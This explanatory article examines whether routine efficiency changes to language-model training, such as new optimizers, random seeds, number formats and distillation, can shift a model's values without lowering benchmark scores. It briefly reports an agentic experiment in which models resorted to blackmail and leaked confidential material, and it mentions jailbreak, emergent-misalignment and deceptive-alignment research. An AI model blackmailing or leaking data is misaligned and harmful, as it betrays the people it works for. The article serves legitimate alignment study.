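# How Routine Efficiency Changes to AI Training Can Alter a Model's Values

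## What is a value-neutral change to AI training?

Developers train a large language model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model produces text in the way they want. Training has several stages, takes weeks or months, and is expensive, so developers look for ways to make it cheaper. They switch to a faster optimizer, remove duplicate documents from the training data, store numbers with fewer digits, or train a small model on a large model's outputs. An *efficiency change* is a change like these that a developer makes to save compute, time, memory or money, without intending to alter how the model behaves.

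A *value-neutral change* to AI training is one after which training yields the same values as before, or the same spread of values over repeated runs. (The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger uses "value-neutral" in a different sense.) The definition applies whether an engineer or an AI system writes the change. A change that makes training more efficient may still alter the model's behaviour, because the new pipeline produces different weights than the old one would have. The new model may favour different positions on contested questions or act differently when left unsupervised on a long task.

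### A training pipeline from start to finish

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their whole training pipeline. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage in the making of two open models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The larger model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 GPUs, a cost of $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

Pretraining and its two short follow-up stages took about 47 of those days. The model processes trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, academic PDFs and code, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The *loss* is the penalty for a bad guess:

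$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities they produce. The penalty is about 0.69 if the model gives the true next token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gives 0.01. The *gradient* lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The *optimizer* is the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, Adam rescales each weight's step using running averages of past gradients, and the newer Muon works on whole matrices of weights at once. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during the run.

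Developers can save a lot of compute at this stage. Deduplication avoids using compute on text the model has already seen. The Olmo team chose a data mixture by training small trial models, with at most a billion weights, instead of doing full-size runs. The team also used sliding-window attention in three of every four layers. This limits each token's attention to 4,096 earlier tokens, which reduces the compute needed to process long texts.

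*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a much larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes more extensive changes. The model has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them on any one token, a design called mixture-of-experts. With a context of a million tokens, its compressed attention cuts the computation per token to 27% of the previous model's and the memory for stored context to 10%. DeepSeek also switched to the Muon optimizer for most of the weights, to speed up convergence and make training more stable.

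*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an even more routine change in a successor model. Adam stores extra numbers for every weight it updates, and DeepSeek had just added a large block of new weights. The engineers therefore updated those weights, the token embeddings and the prediction head with a momentum-based rule that needs only one stored buffer. The paper's stated reasons are memory and better performance, neither of which appears to concern the model's values.

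After the main run, the Olmo team continued training on 100 billion tokens of selected maths, code and question-answering data. They did this in two parallel runs, merged the weights, and finished with a short stage on long documents.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. The loss has the same form as before, but the developer now computes it on example responses to instructions, so the model learns to answer instead of only continuing text. The examples are the expensive part, so developers usually have another model write them. For the Alpaca dataset, people wrote 175 instruction-and-answer pairs, from which an OpenAI model generated about 52,000. Developers also reuse whole stages. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, the variant that answers directly shares an SFT stage with the variant that reasons at length, because the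 shared stage improved maths and code scores without making answers longer.

In preference optimization the developer trains on comparisons. For a prompt $x$ there is a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. The older method, PPO, first trains a separate reward model on these comparisons and then trains the language model to score highly while staying close to a frozen reference copy of itself. DPO saves the reward model by working on the pairs directly:

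$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\beta$ sets how strongly the comparison counts, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen copy. SimPO saves the frozen copy as well. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token, $a_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) / |y|$, where $|y|$ is the length of the response, and its loss is

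$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\,\big(a_\theta(y_w) - a_\theta(y_l)\big) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The number $\gamma$ is a fixed margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one. SimPO uses a different loss from DPO, rather than a more efficient way to compute the same loss, and nothing in it ties the new model to the old one.

Reinforcement learning (RL) often follows. A generator writes answers, and a trainer uses their scores to compute updates to the model. Ettinger and colleagues report making this stage four times faster. DeepSeek replaced its final mixed RL stage with distillation, in which a student model writes its own text and trains to match the token probabilities of more than ten specialist teachers.

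Finally, developers compress the model for use. *DeepSeek-V4* describes storing most of the expert weights in four bits each, which saves memory and speeds up answers. The engineers began rounding the weights during the later stages of training so that the model could adapt to the loss of precision.

### Values, measured by behaviour

A model's *values* are its stable tendencies to favour some outcomes, stances or goals over others. Researchers infer them from its behaviour, above all in situations unlike its training, so they can study a model's values without settling whether it has an inner life.

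Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, gave one part of this a precise form. For a topic such as immigration, they define a model's value by three average probabilities, one for each stance $s$ (support, neutral or oppose). With $n$ questions on the topic and $m$ answers to each, where $y_{ij}$ is the model's $j$-th answer to question $x_i$, the average for a stance comes to

$$\bar{p}_s = \frac{1}{nm} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m} p(s \mid x_i, y_{ij})$$

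A model's value on a topic is the set of probabilities that its answer to a question supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral, averaged over many questions $x$ on that topic. The three averages add up to one. For example, a model's value on immigration might be 0.3 support, 0.6 neutral and 0.1 oppose.

The team used 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, and sampled five answers of at most 256 tokens to each question. GPT-4o judged the stance of each answer. Two of the researchers checked 100 of its judgments by hand and agreed with 92%. A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same label in about 93% of 25,000 cases. To measure change, the team subtracted one checkpoint's number for each stance from another's and called the result *drift magnitude*. The same subtraction would also work for comparing two models from different pipelines.

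This measure works well within a fairly narrow scope. "Neutral" covers both balanced answers and refusals to answer, which are rather different behaviors. Averaging over a topic can hide two shifts that cancel out, and the measure doesn't cover tendencies outside the 11 topics.

The bigger gap is between stances and goals. A short answer about immigration is weak evidence of what a model will do over hours of work with access to someone's email. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put models from several developers into a fictional company, with sensitive information and the power to send messages. Models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked confidential material. These models do well on ordinary safety and judgment tests, and they misbehaved only once they had autonomy and conflicting goals. A similar gap appears even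 within conversation. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) compared the values that models express with the dialogue they go on to write across 4,941 scenarios, and found consistent mismatches, even when the models reasoned explicitly first.

Asking a model what it would do does not reliably close the gap. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this with twelve model configurations and nine behavioural evaluations, some of them involving long tasks with tools. When models predicted their own behaviour from a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their measured behaviour at only +0.04. Framing the question as a conflict between the model's stated values raised the correlation to +0.09. This result doesn't discredit the stance measure, because predicting one's own behaviour is different from giving an opinion,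 but it does mean that questioning a model can't replace observing how it acts.

### Inductive bias

A change of optimizer or number format can affect a model's values because the training data do not fully determine them. Suppose that in every training example the honest answer is also the one that pleases the user. A model that has learned to be honest and a model that has learned to please will both fit those examples perfectly, but they will behave differently when the honest answer would displease the user. Researchers use the word *underspecification* when the data and loss are compatible with several solutions that behave differently outside the training examples.

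*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a training procedure reach one solution rather than others that fit the data equally well. The architecture, starting weights, order of the data and optimizer all contribute to it.

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why the optimizer's role is easy to overlook. Much of the field's intuition comes from convex problems, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl and every sound optimizer reaches the bottom, so optimizers differ only in speed. A neural network's loss has many low points. Different optimizers can settle in different ones, and the resulting models may differ in kind even when their losses are about equal. Researchers have nevertheless judged optimizers mostly by how fast they converge. The work is a position paper that discusses properties such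 as forgetting and the structure of internal representations, and it leaves open whether the point extends to values.

### Three claims that sound alike

When a developer announces that a change "doesn't affect the model", the sentence can carry any of three meanings.

Calling a change "value-neutral" may mean that nobody made it in order to alter the model's values. This is true of every efficiency change by definition, so it is no evidence about whether the change altered those values.

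Calling a change value-neutral may mean that the new model scores as well as the old one on the benchmarks. Establishing this takes considerable work. The Olmo team built a dedicated set of tests for such decisions, used 23,000 benchmark results from 70 other models to help group them, and dropped the ones that were too noisy. The tests cover maths, code, reading, and science and general knowledge. This is a sensible way to choose a data mixture, but a change that altered the model's stances and left those abilities intact would also pass.

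A change to AI training is value-neutral only if the resulting model has the same values it would have had without the change.

A model's values can change without its benchmark scores falling. Bhatia and colleagues ran standard benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag on their models during fine-tuning and saw no degradation. Over the same training, a small Llama 3 model fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, became more neutral on immigration, with its probability of a neutral stance rising by 0.38. When they fine-tuned the same base model on Alpaca instead, that probability changed by 0.01 and the model moved by 0.15 towards support. People typically use both datasets to teach a model to follow instructions. Anyone watching only the benchmarks would have missed the shift in stance. However, fine-tuning is supposed to change a model, so this isn't a test of an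 efficiency change, and the finding of no degradation doesn't rule out that scores rose.

Blandfort and Pawar's results hint at why this is so. They estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour across situations is specific to that model rather than shared with others. On a capability test, the model-specific share was about 0.04, because models mostly do worse on the same subjects. On tests of whether an agent keeps to its instructions and policies, it reached about 0.97. They trust these figures only for ranking the tests, because the values depend on which models are compared. If the ranking holds, capability tests are a poor place to look for differences in how models choose to act.

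A value-neutral change doesn't have to leave benchmark scores the same, either. An optimizer that makes a model better at algebra without changing its values is value-neutral, however much the scores change.

### One model, or the spread over many runs

"The same values as before" is ambiguous in another way, because training is partly random. The starting weights are random, the data are shuffled, and in RL the model samples its own answers. The arithmetic can also vary, because computers round after each addition and the result of a sum can therefore depend on its order. In double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. The processors in a GPU often add gradients in the order they finish, which can change from run to run. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that the company wrote to fix this order, so that repeating a computation gives the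 same result, bit for bit. This removes the variation from rounding, but the random seed is still an arbitrary choice. The seed determines the shuffling and the starting weights, so a different seed would have produced a different model.

From seed $r$, the old pipeline produces a model $A(r)$ and the changed pipeline produces a model $A'(r)$. The change is strictly neutral if $A'(r)$ has the same values as $A(r)$ for every seed. It is loosely neutral if the values of $A'(r)$ have the same distribution over seeds as those of $A(r)$. Strict neutrality implies loose neutrality, but a change can be loosely neutral even if no pair of models from the same seed matches. Loose neutrality is probably the most that anyone can reasonably ask of a change that alters the course of training, since even the old pipeline produces models with different values from different seeds.

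It is also much harder to check. Suppose 5 in 100 runs of the old pipeline yield a model that hides its mistakes, and the change raises this to 20 in 100. A developer who trains one model each way will get two models that admit their mistakes about three times out of four (0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76), and will conclude that the change had no effect. Comparing averages can also miss a difference, because a pipeline whose models all sit at 0.5 support on some topic has the same average as one whose models split evenly between 0.2 and 0.8. Measuring the spread takes many runs. At the price of the large Olmo model, a hundred runs of one pipeline would cost $275 million, and the comparison would require another hundred runs of the other.

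Developers often make efficiency changes to training, and they can usually confirm that they didn't intend to alter the model's values and that its evaluation scores held up. Which of these changes, if any, can be shown to leave the model's values unchanged?

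## Why can equally good training runs produce different goals?

An engineer who trains a model twice on the same data, changing only the random seed, usually gets two models with nearly the same test scores. The two models can still behave differently on inputs unlike the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, documented this in image recognition, medicine and language. They express this underspecification as a set of models. Let $R_P(f)$ be the average loss of a model $f$ on the training distribution $P$, and let $\varepsilon$ be a difference in loss too small to matter. The pipeline can then return any model in the set

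$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : R_P(f) \le \min_g R_P(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

and more test data from $P$ will not tell these models apart.

One known reason models fail in use is that their training data reward the wrong feature. A skin-cancer classifier, for example, may rely on the ink that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. This alone does not explain why models trained on the same data can differ in how badly they fail. D'Amour's team trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about twenty times as large.

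Their language experiment is more closely related to values. The team pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models agreed well with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The team then tested whether each model rated "a woman" as more similar to an occupation when more women work in it. The correlation between a model's ratings and real employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a model's test performance barely predicted how strong that correlation was.

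D'Amour and colleagues concluded that choices made for convenience, such as how to initialize the weights or schedule the step sizes, can determine how a model behaves in use without affecting its test scores. Many efficiency changes are choices of this kind.

### Goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue a different goal from the one intended. They trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

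*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals, $U$ and $\tilde{U}$, if both have the same optimal policies in every training situation. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" meet this condition as long as the coin stays at the end. Reward can't separate the two goals, so which one the model learns depends on the training procedure's inductive bias.

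A developer who has noticed an ambiguity can often remove it. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But developers can't do this for ambiguities they haven't noticed, and a language model's training data probably contain a great many.

### The maze study

Langosco's team also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze. In training, going to the yellow object and going to the line earned the same reward. When the team then offered the agent a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They described their experimental results as consistent across random seeds, so it seemed that agents of this kind generalize by colour.

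In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated the experiment on a much larger scale. They redrew the objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends, which cut a training run from about 40 GPU hours to 40 GPU minutes. This let them train 100 agents for 10 million steps each, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes. Across all their experiments, they trained more than 1,000 agents and ran over 10 million test episodes.

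The researchers measured skill and preference separately. They measured skill by how many steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent took about 4, and an agent moving at random took about 96. They measured preference by how often an agent reached one object before the other. Agents heading for a line accidentally stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated 80% as a full preference.

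With a red line and a yellow gem, most agents stayed skilled and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study. A few were just as skilled but had no preference. The researchers then replaced the red line with a green one. Many agents now preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem, and most navigated as well as before. These agents had the same training data source, reward and code, so their goals differed only because of the seed.

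The agents receive each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red and green together, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either grid. Ramanauskas and Şimşek proposed that this explains the different goals, with agents that rely on the green grid going for the green line and those that rely on the red grid going for the gem. To check this, they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and gave them a choice between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in this test explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the gem to a red line. This supports the explanation, but the researchers had expected a closer fit.

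They also looked for rare behaviour by training 512 agents to find a white line. Only one, Agent-439, strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while also being highly skilled. A developer who trained ten agents would almost certainly not have seen this behaviour.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek concluded that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour may no longer be true after retraining with another seed. They acknowledge that their mazes may be too simple for agents to learn anything meaningful about colour and shape. A preference for a colour channel is also very different from a value. The study still shows why seed effects are hard to test for. Nearly all the agents seemed to have the same preference when the line was red, and their differences appeared only when it was changed to green.

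### Seed effects in language models

The most direct test on language models concerns refusals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 models of a billion weights each, from 25 pretraining datasets with three seeds per dataset. They made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order, for 150 models in all. They sampled 20 answers from each model to each of about 3,200 harmful requests and measured how closely pairs of models agreed on which requests to refuse. The correlations below are corrected for the noise in sampling answers.

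| What differs between the two models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the order of examples in later training | 0.984 |
| The pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| The pretraining seed and the dataset | 0.779 |

Two models from different pretraining runs on the same data agreed only slightly more than two models trained on different data. The dataset mattered more for how often a model refused overall, explaining about 49% of the variation, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the later training seed, although these shares are very uncertain. A developer who tracked only the refusal rate would therefore miss much of what a new run changes.

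Larger models also vary between seeds after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, with 8 to 671 billion weights, on narrow tasks such as writing insecure code. This can cause broadly harmful behaviour, known as emergent misalignment, but only two of the 12 models showed it consistently across seeds. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), training a model to answer in a certain style raised its rate of stereotyped answers by 1.24, 0.57 or 0.66 percentage points, depending on the seed. The largest increase was more than twice the smallest, and the two smaller increases could be noise.

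These studies measure refusals, harmful answers and stereotypes, which are closer to values than a maze agent's colour preference is. None of them shows that changing the random seed can give a language model a different long-term goal.

### From seeds to efficiency changes

A new random seed is about the smallest change anyone can make to a training run, since the data, code and loss function stay the same. If it can change the goal a model pursues, so can anything else that perturbs training, including a new optimizer or number format.

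Even fixing the seed may not be enough to make training runs produce the same goals. Chang and colleagues pretrained one of their models twice more from its original seed, with identical starting weights and data order, so only the hardware, the software and small rounding differences could vary. After safety training, models from these three runs correlated at 0.844 on average, compared with 0.814 for different seeds on the same dataset and 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run. The two reruns used the same hardware and software but still correlated at only 0.851. A likely reason, which Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect*, is that training has an early chaotic phase in which extremely small perturbations reliably send otherwise identical runs in different directions. This sensitivity fades quickly as training continues.

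Developers can therefore easily blame an efficiency change for a difference it didn't cause. Suppose a developer switches to a more efficient number format, retrains, and finds that the new model refuses different requests. Retraining in the old format might also have changed which requests the model refuses. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats variation between seeds as the control condition for any such comparison, because it shows how much results vary when nothing but the seed changes. In that project, the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large as the sampling error that researchers usually report. In *Why2Speak* (2026), reinforcement learning runs with the same reward differed more from each other than the two rewards under comparison did. For one reward, the measured effect changed sign between seeds.

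A change to training is still loosely neutral if it only affects which runs reach which outcome, but some small changes affect how often each outcome occurs. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) describes small models that learn to sort lists by one of two methods, depending on the random seed. When the initial weights in both layers had a scale of 0.010, 26% of models learned one of the methods. When the second layer's scale was raised to 0.013, 100% learned that method. An engineer might make a change that small just to stabilize training.

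### The dispute over path dependence

How much this matters for large models depends on whether training is *path dependent*, meaning that the finished model depends on what happened during training. Evan Hubinger described two possibilities in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* If path dependence is high, chance events early in training can lead runs of the same recipe to very different models, while if it is low, similar training processes reach essentially the same simple solution. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence, but he considered both possible and described a continuum between them.

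As evidence for high path dependence, he pointed to fine-tuned copies of BERT that had seen the same data but generalized differently. The refusal results are stronger evidence, since they cover whole pretraining runs of models that can hold a conversation. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) adds some evidence from preference optimization. It compared two ways of reaching the same final $\beta$ in DPO. Models that trained at 0.01 throughout scored +0.29 on a measure of logic, while models that trained at 0.02 and then at 0.01 scored −0.12. However, the second group trained for twice as many steps, so the path may not have caused the difference.

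As evidence for low path dependence, Hubinger cited *grokking*, in which a small model relies on memorized arithmetic examples for a long time before learning an exact general method. He also cited work by Mingard and others, who compared gradient descent with drawing weights at random and keeping only those that perform well. Both procedures tended to produce roughly the same solutions, so the training path seemed to matter little.

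Later work on language models adds evidence for this side. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes and found language modelling largely stable, with some exceptions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models from different seeds disagree about the next token. The models first grew more alike, then diverged. All but the smallest then slowly converged again, and larger models did so faster, which suggests that scale makes training more consistent. But models agreed sooner and more reliably on common words than on rare ones, so high average agreement could hide disagreement in unusual situations, where differences in values tend to appear.

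The strongest claim of convergence is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that more capable models represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when their architectures and data differ. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for such convergence "already overwhelming". In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a more limited convergence. After calibration, larger models still agree more about which inputs are close neighbours, but most of the growth in a broader measure of similarity disappears. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights represented inputs similarly but reasoned differently. Untrained models were even more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on a common similarity score), so some of the resemblance comes from the architecture.

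Even if two models represented the world in exactly the same way, they could still have different values. One could have learned to be honest and the other to please, and they could act differently as a result.

Under high path dependence, even a trivial efficiency change can give a particular run different values, and changes early in training are the most dangerous. A developer would have to examine each finished model, because finding no problem in one run is weak evidence about the next. One advantage, as the forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* points out, is that properties that form early tend to persist, so a check in the middle of training is more informative about the final model.

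When training has low path dependence, differences in seed, data order and rounding have little lasting effect. Some efficiency changes can still be unsafe. If a new optimizer or architecture alters which solution training favours, it will push every run in the same direction. This shift would be easier to detect, because comparing a few runs of each pipeline would reveal it.

The degree of path dependence may well differ between training processes, as a commenter on the forum post argued. The commenter also noted that low path dependence is much harder to establish than high, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. Chang and colleagues have good evidence of high path dependence for refusals in billion-weight models. Nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model.

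## How does the optimizer affect what a model comes to value?

Switching optimizers changes only the rule for updating the weights and keeps the same data and loss. The update rule alone can determine what a model does when the cues it learned from disagree, even in a model with just four weights.

Suppose the model must predict a label that is either +1 or −1. Every example has one strong cue of size 2 and three weak cues of size 1, and during training all four cues have the same sign as the label. An example with the label +1 is therefore $x = (2, 1, 1, 1)$. The model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results, and training reduces the squared difference between this score and the label. Any weights that satisfy

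$$2w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4 = 1$$

fit the training data perfectly, and there are infinitely many of them.

Training starts with all four weights at zero. Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, which here is proportional to the size of its cue, so the weight on the strong cue grows twice as fast as the others. Training ends at $(2, 1, 1, 1)/7$. Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount and ends at $(1, 1, 1, 1)/5$. Sign descent is an idealized version of Adam, which divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

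The two models disagree on an example in which the strong cue points to +1 and the weak cues point to −1, so that $x = (2, -1, -1, -1)$. The gradient-descent model scores (4 − 3)/7 = +1/7 and follows the strong cue, while the sign-descent model scores (2 − 3)/5 = −1/5 and follows the weak cues.

If the strong cue indicated that the user will like an answer, and the three weak cues indicated that the answer is true, gradient descent would produce a model that pleases the user, while sign descent would produce one that tells the truth. Neither optimizer is safer in general, because swapping what the cues indicate would reverse the results.

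### The margin each optimizer maximizes

Theorists describe which of the perfect solutions an optimizer reaches in terms of a *margin*:

$$\gamma(\theta) = \min_i \; y_i \, f\!\left(x_i; \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|}\right)$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of example $i$, $f$ is the model's score, and $\|\theta\|$ is the overall size of the weights. The margin measures how narrowly the model gets its hardest training example right after the weights are scaled to size one. The margin depends on how we measure size. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest absolute value of any weight.

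| | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | (2, 1, 1, 1)/7 | (1, 1, 1, 1)/5 |
| Score on a training example | 1 | 1 |
| Score when the cues conflict | +1/7 | −1/5 |
| Margin, using the $\ell_2$ norm | 2.65 | 2.50 |
| Margin, using the $\ell_\infty$ norm | 3.50 | 5.00 |

In the four-cue example, gradient descent reaches the largest possible $\ell_2$ margin and sign descent the largest possible $\ell_\infty$ margin. Researchers first proved such results for linear models. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended them to a class of nonlinear networks, where gradient descent with momentum is biased towards a large $\ell_2$ margin and Adam towards a large $\ell_\infty$ margin. Muon is biased towards a large margin relative to the spectral norm, which is the most that a weight matrix can stretch any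 input.

The proofs assume that the task has only two classes, the learning rate shrinks over time, and the weights settle into a fixed direction that classifies every training example correctly. Even then, the solution only meets the local conditions for a maximum margin, so a larger margin may exist elsewhere. A language model in pretraining predicts one of many thousands of tokens and never fits all its data, so the theorems don't apply to it directly.

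In theory, even a tiny change to the optimizer can matter. Adam adds a very small constant to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Gronich and Vardi left it out of their proofs because it is negligible in practice. An earlier analysis of a simplified Adam kept it and found a bias towards the $\ell_2$ margin, as with gradient descent, because the gradients eventually become so small that the constant dominates the denominator.

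Optimizers can produce different results even on a convex problem with only one best solution, where they should differ only in speed. In *Adam symmetry theorem*, Dereich, Do and colleagues (2026) studied the simple task of estimating an average from random data that take one of two values. SGD converges to the average, but Adam does so only if the two values are equally likely. For example, if the data are 1 in a tenth of cases and 0 otherwise, Adam does not converge to the average of 0.1. Larger batches reduce this error, as does averaging the squared gradients over a longer period.

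### Muon and the order of learning

Muon works on the gradient of a whole weight matrix. Any matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each of which links one direction in the input to one direction in the output. The strength of a pattern is its *singular value*. Writing the gradient (with momentum) as $G = USV^\top$, where $S$ holds the singular values, Muon's update is

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^\top$$

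Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. Muon leaves out $S$, which sets every nonzero singular value of the step to one. If a gradient contains two patterns with strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent moves four times as far along the stronger pattern, while Muon moves equally far along both. Computing this decomposition exactly at every step would be too slow, so Muon uses a quick approximation.

Adam evens out individual weights, while Muon evens out patterns across a matrix, so the two can produce different results. In the four-cue example, Muon would reach the same weights as gradient descent, because the weights form a single row, which has only one singular value.

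*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) examines how Muon affects the order in which a network learns. In a two-layer network without nonlinearities, gradient descent learns the patterns in the data one at a time, starting with the strongest, and pauses before each. An idealized Muon learns them all at the same time. At time $t$, a pattern with full strength $s$ has reached strength $\min(t^2, s)$, so a pattern of strength 1 is complete at time 1 and a pattern of strength 4 at time 2.

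Networks trained with gradient descent learn in stages, passing through simple solutions before complicated ones. Researchers call this a *simplicity bias*. Muon trains faster because it skips the pauses between stages, but this also removes the simplicity bias.

The team tested whether this matters in an ordinary image classifier, using the full version of Muon. They added one bright pixel to each picture of a handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the digit, so a classifier could succeed by using either the digit or the pixel. After training, they tested the models on images in which the two did not match, such as a 7 with the pixel for 6. The model trained with SGD relied more on the digit, and the model trained with Muon relied more on the pixel. Training for ten times as long did not appear to change the outcome for SGD.

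Dragutinović and colleagues also found that a simple classifier reading only the last hidden layer could recover both the digit and the pixel perfectly, whichever optimizer had trained the model. The two models had therefore learned the same cues but acted on different ones. This is closer to a difference in values than a difference in ability would be, although a preference for pixels is not a value.

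When the team made the pixel brighter, SGD lost its advantage and did worse than Muon at recognizing digits without the pixel. SGD favours the stronger cue, which is the digit when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright. This fits the four-cue example, in which gradient descent also followed the strongest cue.

It also helps explain why earlier work favoured Adam. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared Adam with SGD on six datasets that contain misleading cues, such as photographs of birds in which the background usually indicates the species. Adam did better on all six. On artificial data with two informative features, they showed that gradient descent used only one feature, while Adam used both. Learning several cues at once helps in datasets like these because the misleading cue tends to be the easier one to learn. They also noted that a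 simplicity bias can be useful.

To predict whether a new optimizer would make a model more honest, a developer would therefore need to know which cues in the training data are strong, and nobody has a list of those cues for a dataset of trillions of tokens.

### One rule or many separate habits

Simplicity bias can also help a network find a rule that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues tested this on a network with seven input domains and seven output domains, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Each input domain had its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and the network had to turn each number into the right output. All the domains shared one hidden layer. During training, they paired each input domain with only two output domains, so the network saw 14 of the 49 possible combinations.

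When trained with SGD, the network gave the right outputs for all 49 combinations. When trained with a simplified version of Muon, it fitted the 14 training combinations perfectly but did poorly on the others. The difference comes from the hidden layer, which used about four dimensions after training with SGD, one for each number, but many more after training with the simplified Muon, a sign of memorization.

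The cause is again how fast each pathway grows. Under gradient descent, a pathway that serves every combination receives updates from all of them, so it grows much faster than a pathway that serves only one. Muon's equal steps remove this advantage, so which pathway dominates depends on other conditions, such as the random starting weights.

A model might learn honesty as a single rule, or as separate habits for medical questions, code reviews and so on. Separate habits would be less likely to carry over to a new kind of conversation. It is a reasonable hypothesis that a faster optimizer could affect which of these a model learns, but the experiment did not test it.

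### How far the small experiments carry

These experiments took minutes on a single GPU. The results were much more fragile when Dragutinović and colleagues moved to a small transformer, the architecture behind language models. They trained it to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested it on steps of −2. The model could do this when trained with SGD but not with Muon. SGD's advantage disappeared when they switched to cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, when they added layer normalization, and when they added the feed-forward layers found in ordinary transformers. In each case, the model failed on the new step with both optimizers.

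SGD is also the wrong baseline for most language model developers, who would be switching from Adam to Muon. Adam failed the same counting test. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that simplified versions of Adam and Muon follow exactly the same course in one simple type of network. Models trained with Adam may therefore already show much of what distinguishes Muon from SGD.

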